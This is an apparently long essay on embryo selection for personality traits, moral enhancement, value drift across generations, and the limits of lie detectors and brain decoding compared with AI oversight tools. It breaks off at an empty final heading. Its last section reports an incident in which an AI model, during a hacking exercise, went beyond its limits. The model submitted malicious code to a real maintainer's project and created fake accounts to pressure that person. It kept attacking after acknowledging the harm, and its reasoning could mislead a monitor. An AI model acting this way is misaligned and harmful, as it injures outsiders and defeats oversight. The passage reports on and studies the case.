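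Better data may not help much. The new study's scores predicted every trait except agreeableness better than those of the previous large study, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and Liu, 2024). Even with a perfect score built from the common variants that the new study measured, agreeableness would shift by only 0.24 SD. Twin and family studies put the heritability of personality at about 40%, far above what common variants explain. Rare variants may account for part of the gap. But Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* reports that Michel Nivard, who helped lead the new study, expects some genetic influence to remain unexplained even after geneticists have mapped those variants. One developer of embryo editing suspects that personality depends heavily on combinations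 of genes, and that working these out would take data from at least a few million people.

Low aggression is a more promising target. In 2021 Richard Karlsson Linnér and collaborators combined data on about 1.5 million people to build a genetic score for "externalising", meaning poor self-control and rule-breaking. The score explained about 10% of the variance in externalising, and kept roughly three quarters of its strength when siblings were compared. By the same formula, choosing the lowest-scoring of ten embryos would reduce externalising by about 0.26 SD. But the score is based on attention problems, smoking, alcohol and cannabis use, sexual history and willingness to take risks, and includes no direct measure of violence, so parents who used it would be selecting for caution and compliance as much as for gentleness.

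Repeated selection in the laboratory would be far more powerful. Raising the genetic score for agreeableness to 10 SD above average would raise agreeableness by about 1 SD, if the score still predicts the trait at that extreme. Only about one enhanced child in 1,000 would then be more than 2 SD below today's average, though one in six would still be less agreeable than the average person today. As with other extreme scores, the effects would be uncertain. Schwaba and colleagues found that variants linked to conscientiousness are also associated with compulsive disorders, and that those linked to openness are associated with several kinds of mental illness. Variants linked to agreeableness looked mildly protective.

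### The argument for moral enhancement

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for improving people's morals by biological means. They argued that as science advances, smaller groups, and eventually individuals, become able to build weapons that kill enormous numbers of people. Making people more intelligent speeds up the science and increases the number who could use it. Even if nearly everyone is decent, a few who are not could cause a catastrophe. They concluded that research on cognitive enhancement must go together with research on moral enhancement. They proposed strengthening altruism and the sense of fairness, which they argued have a biological basis. They thought a practical method was probably distant, and counted this as a reason against cognitive enhancement in the meantime, though not necessarily a decisive one.

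Their argument requires much more than raising average kindness. If a handful of people can cause a catastrophe, the safeguard has to leave almost no one dangerous, and reducing the number of very disagreeable people from 23 in a thousand to 17 would fall far short of that. Agreeableness is also only a rough guide to who is dangerous, since a person can be pleasant to everyone they meet and still be devoted to a murderous cause.

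The philosopher John Harris replied that moral enhancement threatens freedom. In his view, goodness has value only if a person could have done wrong, so a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove that value. He preferred to improve people's reasoning, because much wrongdoing, such as racism, rests partly on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu answered that some people are naturally kind, and nobody considers them less free than cruel people. Their answer is convincing for genetic selection, because a more agreeable person still decides how to act. Harris's objection is stronger against a device that blocked bad actions.

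A more practical difficulty is that people disagree about which traits to select. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to oneself, and can make someone crueller to outsiders. Agreeableness may make people more willing to obey harmful orders. In 2015 Laurent Bègue and collaborators tested the personalities of 66 people who had taken part in a fake French game show modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. The host had told them to give another contestant electric shocks, and the more agreeable and conscientious participants had been willing to give stronger ones. The study was small, but its result makes sense, because refusing an order means being unpleasant to the person who gives it. A researcher who discovers that a laboratory's AI system is unsafe may likewise need to be disagreeable enough to say so.

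Parents may not want moral enhancement at all. In a 2008 study by Jason Riis and collaborators, young Americans were much less willing to take a hypothetical drug that made them kinder than one that improved their memory, largely because they saw kindness as part of who they were. Choosing for a child is different, but parents may also hesitate for selfish reasons. Agreeable people tend to earn somewhat less, and a parent who is paying for a competitive advantage may not want to lose part of it. If only the kindest parents choose kindness for their children, moral enhancement won't reach the families where it is most needed as a safeguard.

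One answer to parents' reluctance is to subsidize enhancement. In the discussion under *New cause area*, a commenter imagined a charity that offers free enhancement and proposed "bundling", in which families could have the cognitive upgrade if they also accepted a moral one. The commenter acknowledged that someone would have to define moral improvement and that the arrangement might be paternalistic. The condition would also bind only families who needed the subsidy, since parents who paid for themselves could choose intelligence alone. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that society has a strong claim to equal access because the same technology prevents disease. A condition that binds only poorer families fits badly with equal access.

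### Whether to select personality at all

Benson-Tilsen favours working out how to influence personality well but wants more caution than with intelligence. Personality is harder to measure, its genetics may be more complicated, and changing it could have more unforeseen effects. Parents could easily choose badly, for instance by asking for a very disagreeable child without understanding what that means. Governments and parents could misuse the technique to produce obedient people. Choosing someone's personality also interferes with their values in ways nobody understands. Benson-Tilsen still expects to support small changes within the ordinary human range.

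Another participant in an online discussion thought that parents should never select for values or for the personality traits behind them, and illustrated this with two versions of a girl called Sally. Her very conservative parents give both greater abilities. They also select one for conformity and social anxiety, so that she will carry on the family's traditions, and leave the other's personality to chance. The commenter argued that nearly every possible Sally would approve of greater ability because it helps her whatever she wants, whereas choosing her personality favours the Sallys who agree with the parents and stops others from being born. The commenter added that people can escape indoctrination but cannot rewire their own brains, and that a conformist child may never dare to complain.

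Benson-Tilsen answered that parents already try to make their children kind or brave, and that leaving genes to chance isn't neutral, since evolution shaped the odds, and not for the child's sake. Some traits, such as a little more courage than average, help with almost any plan of life. The critic agreed about kindness, wisdom and courage, which removes much of the disagreement. There is still a distinction between traits that serve the child's purposes and traits that serve the parents'. This distinction is useful, but it puts devotion to a cause among the traits that serve the parents. Parents who selected a child to care about AI safety would be doing the same kind of thing as Sally's parents, even if their cause is better.

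### Selecting for obedience or violence

If a laboratory can score embryos for kindness, its customers can also select for ruthlessness by choosing the embryo with the lowest score. Schwaba and colleagues found that young Americans with lower genetic scores for agreeableness were more likely to have been suspended from school or to have pulled a knife or gun on someone. An army would probably value discipline more than aggression, so a state is more likely to select for obedience. Psychologists already use questionnaires to measure a similar trait, authoritarianism, which the German twin studies found to be substantially heritable.

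With present methods, a dictator would gain very little by selecting embryos for obedience. If a genetic score predicted obedience as well as the existing one predicts extraversion, choosing the best of ten embryos would make children about 0.21 SD more obedient, and schools and propaganda would surely do more. But if repeated selection raised the score to 10 SD above today's average, the average child would be 1.9 SD more obedient than the average person today, and more obedient than 97% of people.

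Benson-Tilsen points out that such children would still vary. If their "obedience quotient", measured on a scale like that of IQ, averaged 130 with the usual standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% would fall below 100. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* similarly argues that selection can shift a trait such as intelligence but cannot hit a narrow target, because usable genetic effects currently account for only about 20% even of IQ. Some of these children would therefore be independent enough to protest about what was done to them. But a ruler does not need every subject to be obedient. Out of a million such children, roughly 977,000 would be more obedient than the average person today, and the police could deal with many of the rest.

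It is unclear whether states would try to do this. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen observes that governments could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing, and apparently do not. Controlling reproduction takes large-scale violence, and genetic selection also requires geneticists, doctors and DNA data from the right population. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the temptation will grow as the methods improve. The need for violence may not deter every government, since China enforced birth limits for decades, partly through compulsory sterilisation. A government could also avoid force by making its preferred selection the default in free clinics.

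Movements and parents would not need force. A sect whose members already want obedient children could select for conformity and then raise the children inside the community. Genes and upbringing would then both favor conformity, and the child would be less inclined to resist either. Communities that many young people now leave would have an obvious reason to try this.

Benson-Tilsen opposes any work to improve a genetic score for obedience, but admits that scores for desirable traits may overlap with it. Bègue's game show suggests that agreeableness and conscientiousness are two such traits. Benson-Tilsen also suggests an international rule against governments forcing personality traits on their people, but concedes that the rule would be hard to word precisely.

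*The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen's proposal for the law, would give parents a broad right to choose their children's genomes, with exceptions. States would have no such right, and international bodies could restrict states as much as they liked, for example to prevent the breeding of "supersoldiers". The law could stop parents from removing a core part of human nature, such as empathy or conscience. It could also forbid combining one-in-a-billion disagreeableness (about 6 SD) with one-in-600 lack of conscientiousness (about 3 SD), because the child would probably be an extreme psychopath. Parents could still choose one-in-40 disagreeableness (about 2 SD) with one-in-six lack of conscientiousness (about 1 SD), a profile that Benson-Tilsen thinks might sometimes go with creative genius. Legislators would have to decide the wide range of cases in between.

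The last exception concerns children who could not speak for themselves. Benson-Tilsen relies on children growing up and telling society which choices harmed them, so the law could ban selecting for obedience so strong that a person cannot say anything they have not been told to say. This threshold is too high to protect a woman like Sally, who is able to object but too anxious to do so. The proposal also gives parents a strong right to pass on their own traits, such as being politically conservative, politically liberal, God-fearing or atheistic. Parents could therefore legally select for their own ideology if a score for it existed. The proposal would also rule out compulsory moral enhancement, because it gives parents a very strong right to leave any trait alone.

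### Habermas and the equality of parent and child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation, 2003). He accepted genetic intervention to prevent serious disease, because we can presume that the child would agree to it. Enhancement is different, in his view, because the designed person finds someone else's intention built into their own body. Parents who teach a child give reasons, at least implicitly, which an adolescent can answer and reject. A child whose genes were chosen has no such reasons to answer. The relationship is also one-way, since the child can never design the parents. Habermas feared that designed people would be unable to see their lives as their own, or to see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. He thought that a society of free and equal citizens depends on its members being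 able to see themselves in this way.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Nicholas Agar has developed, is that upbringing also shapes character without the child's consent. No child chooses their first language, the religion they are taught when young or how affectionate their parents are, and the effects of some of these influences are as hard to undo as those of genes. Nobody consents to the genes they get by chance, either. If parents may try to make a child kind by example, it is hard to see why trying to do so through embryo selection should destroy the child's standing as an equal.

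This reply shows that the lack of consent can't be the whole objection. It is less convincing on whether the child can answer back, because someone raised among Jehovah's Witnesses can leave the religion, as most do, but can't leave their own temperament. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. After a shift of 0.11 SD, nobody could tell which of their feelings came from their parents' choice, and knowing that their parents had tried might affect them more than the genes did. A shift of 2 SD towards obedience would be much more serious, because it would weaken the ability to object that Habermas wanted to protect. With intelligence, the designed child might soon be far more capable than the designers, which would reverse the inequality between them.

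Benson-Tilsen responds to Habermas by proposing to give the children a say in the genetic choices made for the next generation. Parents would have to tell their children which genetic choices they had made, and if many of the children came to regret a particular choice, society should probably restrict it. An adult who resented having been selected for agreeableness could not change their own genome, but they could refuse to select their own children for it and campaign for others to stop.

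## How values change over several generations

Enhanced children will grow up and teach their own children whatever they have come to believe, and they may also choose those children's genes. The founders of an enhancement programme can influence the first generation directly, but they can influence later generations only through people whose values may already have changed.

### From children to great-grandchildren

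In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.5, a couple 2 SD above average in commitment to a cause could expect a child 1 SD above average. If nothing else influences the family, the distance from the average halves again with each generation, to 0.5 SD for the grandchildren and 0.25 SD for the great-grandchildren. About 4% of the great-grandchildren would be at least as committed as the original couple, compared with 2.3% of the general population.

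This calculation assumes that each generation learns only from the one before. That fits the Australian survey, in which grandparents influenced their grandchildren mainly through the parents. Partners, friends, schools and the wider society change the result. The table gives each generation's expected position, in standard deviations from the average in the founders' time.

| Other influences | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
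|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Every descendant marries someone equally committed | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Friends come from a community that also began at 2 SD | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.84 |
| A school or church stays fixed at 2 SD | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Society moves 0.25 SD the other way each generation | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

The second row extends the earlier calculation for two committed parents. It is unrealistic to assume an equally committed partner in every generation, even though couples' views correlate at nearly 0.6 in politics and religion. The third and fourth rows give friends or a school half the weight of parents, roughly the proportion in the Australian figures for religion. Friends slow the decline, but their values drift too. A school that teaches every generation the same doctrine keeps the descendants' average from ever falling below 1 SD.

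Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, found that religious parents pass on only about half of their religiosity, while nonreligious parents almost always raise nonreligious children. According to *The Sociology of Late Secularization*, British church attendance has fallen since 1851 almost as it would if each generation were half as religious as the one before. By 2026, six in ten Britons under 35 had no religion, according to *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026), an analysis of the British Social Attitudes survey by the campaign group Humanists UK.

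The numbers resemble the first row of the table, but the process is different. In the first row, zealous families move towards the average while some average families produce zealots, so society as a whole stays the same. In Britain, hardly anyone moves from no religion to religion. Suppose half of religious parents' children stay religious. If 10% of other parents' children became religious, the religious share of the population would eventually settle at about 17%. If 5% did, it would settle at 9%, and if none did, it would fall to zero. The long-term future of a cause therefore depends heavily on converts. Without them, a movement that retains half of its children needs four children per couple to maintain its size, while one that retains 85%, as the Amish do, needs about 2.4.

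Immigrants provide better evidence about whole communities. In *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019) used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, to reconstruct four generations of families from seven origins, including Ireland, Italy and Mexico. They compared people of the right age and ancestry rather than following actual families. The first generation was born between 1892 and 1916. For each attitude, they counted how many of the seven groups had closed at least half of their gap with the American norm.

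For attitudes to cooperation, such as whether most people are trustworthy, the gap had at least halved in 33% of cases by the second generation and 81% by the fourth. For sexual morality and the role of government, it had at least halved in only 43% of cases by the fourth generation, hardly changed since the second. If a correlation of 0.5 between parents and children were the only influence, a gap would shrink to an eighth of its size over the three steps from the first generation to the fourth. A gap that remains more than half its original size must have kept, on average, at least 79% of its size at each step. Some communities therefore seem to preserve their values far better than separate families would. However, the survey included few first-generation immigrants from some countries, and chance may explain part of the pattern.

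Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that cooperative attitudes converge because they help people deal with the majority. A minority view of taxes or sex gets in the way less, and parents may care more about passing it on. Groups that lived more separately or had stronger family ties also converged less, though seven groups are too few to establish the cause. If the same applies to enhanced people, they should come to share ordinary standards of cooperation as long as they depend on ordinary people for work and company, but they could keep distinctive political views for a century.

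### Choosing genes and partners

A family's genetic tendencies fade more slowly than its teaching does if its members marry within a like-minded group. Suppose the founders are 2 SD above average on a trait with a heritability of 0.4, and genetic effects add up. Their children will average 0.8 SD above the mean for genetic reasons alone. This difference halves with each further generation if the descendants marry outsiders, but stays at about 0.8 SD if they marry only one another.

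Embryo selection could add to changes in values over generations. Choosing the best of ten embryos shifts most personality traits by only about 0.2 standard deviations, but five generations of selection in a closed group would move the average by about 1 standard deviation. Each generation would select according to its own values. If enhancement made people a little less religious, they would have less reason to choose traits that go with faith, and their children would make their own choices from that less religious starting point. After five generations, the group could hold values that nobody planned and the founders would have rejected.

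Couples today hardly sort themselves by genes for intelligence. *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history* reports that, across 47,135 couples, partners' polygenic scores correlated at only 0.04 for intelligence and 0.14 for educational attainment, though the scores are imprecise, so both figures understate the genetic similarity. A gap of 50 IQ points between enhanced and unenhanced people could make this sorting stronger, because people like partners they can talk to, and enhanced people might meet mostly at the same universities and workplaces.

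The groups would grow apart less if more people married between them. If half the parents in each generation of the enhanced group came from outside, and there was no further genetic selection, only 3% of the original genetic difference would remain after five generations. If a tenth came from outside, 59% would remain. Five generations could create a lasting caste with its own customs, though not a new species, and the groups might come into conflict.

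A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* thought a separate class of very intelligent people was unlikely to emerge within a few generations. They expected new methods to spread slowly while older ones reached more families, and parents to want different amounts of enhancement. Selection is also imprecise, so the commenter expected a broad continuum instead of two groups, but admitted that the argument needed numbers.

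The commenter's argument holds for small gains but not for large ones. If two groups differ by 7 IQ points and each has the usual spread, their distributions overlap by about 82%. With a difference of 50 points, the overlap is less than 10%. Imprecise selection would not fill a gap that large. Filling it would take many families with intermediate enhancements, so whether a caste forms depends heavily on how early and how cheaply families can get access.

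### Whether drift is a loss

Our values would have shocked many of our ancestors. A reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, remarks that most people in 1500 would be horrified to see women voting and owning land. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that nearly all past societies would regard ours as a massive regression, and that the values of our descendants, enhanced or not, will probably drift in ways that look just as wrong to us.

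Millidge argues that nobody can test the claim that our ancestors would have reached our values if they had thought for longer, because history ran only once. We could instead declare our descendants' values correct, whatever they turn out to be, but Millidge points out that this would excuse AI systems too. Like our descendants, an AI whose values had moved away from ours would see nothing wrong with them, so a rule that approves every outcome gives no reason to prefer human successors.

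Someone from 1500 would find parts of our morality monstrous and other parts familiar. People then condemned murder, theft and betrayal, and much of what has changed since is whom those rules protect. In *On the abolition of man*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's view that human morality has been broadly similar across cultures and periods. Lewis's collection of quotations illustrates this without proving it.

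*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a post by the writer kh on the forum LessWrong, replies to Millidge with an argument from similarity. The writer assumes that a person's values depend fairly smoothly on what the person is like, so a small change in the person changes their values only slightly. The writer also assumes that people who grow up in present societies mostly have good values. Somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should then have good values too. An AI would differ from present people much more, in both its nature and its upbringing.

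For a single, modest step this is plausible, and the near-zero correlation between intelligence and kindness supports it. But a drift of 0.25 SD per generation adds up to 2.5 SD after ten, and it could go unnoticed because people compare themselves with their parents, not with ancestors they never met. Some steps would also be large. Raising a polygenic score to 10 SD above average would modify people more than "somewhat", and adding thousands of members more intelligent than anyone now alive would do the same to a society. kh partly answers this by arguing that enhancement would proceed slowly enough for people to think about each step, and that the existing gene pool contains a limited number of ways to raise intelligence.

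Similarity to present-day humans is also a doubtful measure of future beings' worth. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an older forum post, proposed valuing future beings to the extent that their experience resembles ours. A commenter objected that a species without love or humour, applying the same rule, would see no value in either if someone invented it.

kh's other argument avoids this problem by distinguishing reflection from replacement. If something that cared only about making a certain kind of molecule took over the world, its success would not show that humanity should have wanted those molecules. If people thought carefully, learned more and came to want them, perhaps they should have. This gives Millidge an answer that does not make every outcome right by definition, because it judges values by how people arrived at them. It does not rule out AI altogether, however. Millidge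 thinks human morality is largely cultural and passes through language, in which case an AI that had learned it from human writing might be able to reflect on it too.

### Whether people would agree after long reflection

Reflection would be more reassuring if everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same values. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, calls the idea that most humans would do so a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Moral theories agree about everyday cases, such as not stealing from the poor, partly because people built them to fit those cases, but they can diverge when taken to extremes. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have similar bodies, educations and even blogs, but with unlimited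 power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

This weakens the similarity argument, because people whose values differ only slightly could want very different futures once they had the power to get them. An enhanced person would be better able than most to follow a principle to its conclusion. But Carlsmith's argument also makes drift among enhanced people look less unusual. If only someone with exactly our values can be trusted with the future, then we can't trust our neighbours, our children, or even ourselves after we change our minds.

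Carlsmith rejects that standard and expects that many people would achieve a lot with the future. He thinks much of the apparent danger comes from imagining anyone with unlimited power. Societies use laws and rival centres of power to live with disagreement, and have never relied on everyone wanting the same things. A commenter added that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who don't share one's values, yet few of us would prefer a planet of 800 million to one of 8 billion. On this view, some drift is tolerable as long as no drifting group becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else.

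### Values that drift too far, and values fixed too early

Hanson thinks cultural drift is already doing damage. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, he compares culture to a car whose driver must correct the steering often enough to stay on the road. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly, and war, famine or disease destroyed those with harmful customs. Today the world's elites share nearly one culture, activists change it quickly, and cultures hardly ever die, so harmful norms can spread everywhere with nothing to correct them. Hanson's leading example is low fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and halt innovation. Groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, would then take over. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish would reach 8 billion in a little under 300 years.

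Separate enhanced communities would restore some of the variety whose loss Hanson regrets, though he warns that splitting the world into insular groups would greatly slow innovation. He judges a culture by whether it survives and multiplies. When readers asked why that should make a culture good, he answered that values which die out achieve nothing. But slavery lasted for thousands of years in successful societies, so survival is at most necessary for values to matter and does not show that they are right. Keeping old customs does not guarantee survival either. The economist Nathan Nunn argues that relying on tradition is often sensible, but that traditions change slowly and can stop working when the world changes.

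The philosopher William MacAskill worries about the opposite danger, that values will stop changing before people have corrected their mistakes. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that values have kept changing partly because people die and cannot fully determine what the next generation believes. Values would change less if people lived much longer or could choose their children's preferences. A dictator would not need to watch subjects who had been designed to approve of him. Even without a dictator, parents who all selected for the morality of their day might end moral progress, if it depends on young people reconsidering old questions.

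MacAskill expects precise control over preferences only after AI has greatly accelerated technological progress, and embryo selection is far less precise. But even imprecise selection could reduce the number of dissenters. If selection for conformity lowered average independence of mind by 0.2 SD in each of five generations, the number of people more than 2 SD above today's average would fall from 23 in a thousand to about one. MacAskill also describes how a government secure for ten years might use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then the next forty. A ruling group that kept power for one generation could similarly use that time to shape the next generation.

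MacAskill's remedy is a long period of safety in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to protect such a debate and limit competition might lock in values itself. He adds that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that values are unusually easy to shape now and will later become harder to change. Germline enhancement would make that claim less contentious, because it would give each generation a new means of shaping the next.

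### Telling moral progress from mere change

If neither survival nor likeness to us makes values good, the best remaining evidence of whether they are good is how they changed. MacAskill considers reason, reflection and empathy the most important ways to improve moral views, although Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has had much influence so far. A change is more likely to be progress if people made it because they learned a relevant fact, found a contradiction in their beliefs or listened to people the old rule harmed. It is less likely to be progress if it spread because it was fashionable or profitable, or because someone altered people's dispositions.

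Lewis drew a similar distinction between initiating the young and conditioning them. A father initiates his son when he teaches him courage because he believes it is good, and he holds himself to the same standard. If he doesn't believe this but finds brave sons useful, he is conditioning the boy, treating him as a farmer treats poultry. Lewis thought the distinction required an objective morality, which many philosophers reject. A weaker version of it requires only reasons that the older generation could also accept.

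We can partly test that version by checking whether older people change their minds too. Voas and Crockett found that religion in Britain declined mainly from one generation to the next, which suggests that less religious people replaced more religious ones, more than that people were persuaded to give up their religion. In the United States, by contrast, support for same-sex marriage rose among the old as well as the young. Such changes of mind are imperfect evidence of improvement, because older people may simply be conforming, and some real improvements may come only after they die. But they are better evidence than the approval of the young, who would approve of their own values either way.

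Enhancement would make the test harder to apply. Parents might not be able to follow the reasoning of a child 50 IQ points above them, and a very able person can be persuasive but wrong. Parents could ask enhanced people raised in different families and countries. If those people independently reached the same unfamiliar conclusion, that would be much stronger evidence than one child's persuasive argument, unless laboratories had used the same polygenic score to select them all.

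## Why a person cannot be inspected, copied or retrained

Parents who can't follow an enhanced child's arguments might look for another way to find out what the child values, but they lack the tools that engineers have for AI systems. Engineers can examine a system's internal workings, run it again from an earlier point, and retrain it if they dislike what it does. Millidge thinks these tools make AI easier to align than people, meaning easier to bring into agreement with the aims of those it affects. Millidge argues that if engineers can't align a system they have so much control over, nobody has any hope of aligning enhanced people.

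### How the mind was formed

Engineers at an AI company know how its models learn because they wrote the learning rule. Training gradually changes a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, so that its output scores better on a measure the company chose. Nobody can write down the equivalent rule for a child. Neuroscientists know that brains learn partly from reward, but not how a brain stores a goal or how a childhood scolding becomes an adult's principle. They can't work this out from the child's genome, because the genome guides the growth of a brain that then learns for decades.

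Engineers can't work out what a particular model has learned from the rule alone, because no one can look through billions of weights and pick out a goal. But they can train a second model with one thing changed and compare the two. Geneticists mostly have to rely on correlations among people who already exist.

Companies also control what a model experiences. They choose its training text, though there is too much for anyone to check in full, and they increasingly build the exercises it practises on. A model can spend its whole existence in a simulation. Police forces sometimes stage a temptation to see whether an officer takes it, but no one can stage a child's entire upbringing. Children talk to strangers, read what they like, and often draw the opposite lesson from the one a teacher intended, especially if they suspect the teacher of propaganda.

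### Lie detectors

Many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they answer. Developers can read this "chain of thought" without the model detecting it. For reasoning that is not in words, they can train a probe, a small program that recognises from the model's internal numbers whether the model is representing a particular idea. The best-known comparable instrument for people is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning.

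The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. When questions concern a specific event, such as a theft, the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening people who haven't been accused of anything is harder because the questions have to be general, and two people who have done the same minor thing may disagree about whether it counts. Fear of being disbelieved can cause the same reactions as lying, and some people may learn to control those reactions.

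To illustrate the problem, the council used the example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test more accurate than the research gives reason to expect. The table also applies the same error rates to a hypothetical group of 1,000 enhanced people, ten of them dangerous.

| Setting of the test | People tested | Dangerous people caught | Dangerous people missed | Innocent people flagged |
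|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10,000 employees | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Sensitive | 1,000 enhanced people | 8 | 2 | 158 |
| Strict | 10,000 employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |
| Strict | 1,000 enhanced people | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Even if one enhanced person in a hundred were dangerous, the sensitive setting would flag about 20 innocent people for every dangerous one. Doctors can often follow an imperfect screening test with a better one, but the council knew of no better test for lying.

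Society would also want to know what an enhanced person will do in the future, but a lie detector at best shows whether they are hiding something now. A person could sincerely pass every test at 20 and change their mind at 40. The National Research Council found no plausible theory that would let an examiner use lies about one kind of misconduct to predict another kind.

Polygraphs may still deter people or frighten them into confessing, but only if people believe the machine works. The council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a dummy. Enhanced people would be hard to bluff this way, because they could read the council's report and stop believing in the machine.

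### Decoding language from the brain

The council thought brain measurements had more potential than the polygraph, but could not say whether they would ever reveal deception as it happened. Since then, researchers have made more progress in working out which words or ideas a person has in mind than in detecting deception.

The best-known result comes from Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), they scanned three people while each listened to 16 hours of stories, and used the scans to build a separate decoder for each person. Given scans of the same person hearing a new story, the decoder usually produced the gist rather than the exact words. For example, it rendered "I don't have my driver's license yet" as "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". When participants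 silently imagined telling one of five short stories, the team could tell which one.

The decoder worked only if the subject cooperated during both training and use. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, so each person had to spend hours in the scanner. Participants could also defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Someone hiding a plan could do the same, or refuse to be scanned.

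Brain decoders had improved by late 2026, but they still could not read a plan from an unwilling person. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of four people. When participants were told which words to say silently, the decoder got 26% to 54% of them wrong. It picked up some less scripted inner speech, such as counting, but did not turn free thought into intelligible sentences.

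Many speech implants detect the brain's commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that this protects privacy, because those commands are weak unless a person is deliberately trying to speak. The inner-speech result weakens that protection, though only for people who already have electrodes in their brains.

Methods that need no surgery are less exact. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* describes a decoder that predicts single words people hear or read. For "night", its five best guesses were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". *Mind captioning* turns brain activity into written descriptions of videos that people are watching or remembering. It presents these as interpretations of mental content, not literal reconstructions, and leaves daydreams and other spontaneous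 images for future work. An approximate description may be good enough for a patient who can't speak, but it would be poor evidence against a suspect, because a decoder that captures only the general topic might not distinguish someone planning an attack from someone worrying about one.

The need for cooperation may also shrink. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, newer methods reuse data from other people and so need less from each new subject. So far these methods have worked on pictures that willing participants actually saw. The review also warns that a decoder might attribute to someone an image they would sincerely deny having imagined, and no outside record could settle whether the decoder was right. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the field will move from decoding language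 to decoding meaning and whole scenarios, and eventually to two-way exchange with the brain, though its lead authors work for a company called Uploading Inc.

Another approach is to search a person's brain data for statistical signs of a trait or a risk. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* treats this as a separate threat to privacy because it doesn't require decoding thoughts. This approach is closer to what a worried society would want, and a person might not be able to defeat it by naming animals. But researchers would have to find the signs in ordinary brains and hope that they meant the same in enhanced ones. If dangerous people were rare, the test would also flag many innocent people, as the polygraph does.

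Millidge expects neuroscience to improve in the decades before enhanced adults exist, but argues that anyone who understood brains well enough to read and edit them freely could probably also copy a brain, or its methods, into software. People would then have advanced AI anyway and less reason to want enhancement. This is plausible for editing, which requires knowing what each part of the brain does, but less so for reading, because present decoders find patterns in brain recordings without anyone understanding how the brain produces them.

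### Replaying a decision

A company can save a model's weights at any moment and restore them later. It can also run several copies from the same saved state and treat each one differently. Doctors can keep a person unconscious for hours, but they cannot return that person to an earlier state.

An incident in July 2026 shows how useful this is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network but left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and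 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted the code. They gave it a summary of its work so far, with up to 16 added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. Then they let it continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They did this 225 times with each of ten models.

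The team also questioned the models separately. When the summary included about four of the added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued attacking in every run, even when the summary included all 16 facts. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

If a human engineer sabotages a laboratory, investigators can't rerun that morning with one fact changed. They can ask the engineer what he or she would have done knowing more, but the answer may predict behaviour no better than Mythos 5's answers did, and an interview alone would have made that model look much safer than it was.

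Even with this much access, the investigators could not establish why the model behaved as it did. They relied heavily on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its decisions. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants too. All the bad arguments they found supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about the training.

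Such reasoning can also mislead an automatic monitor. After a similar incident, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed the problem, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

### Correcting what went wrong

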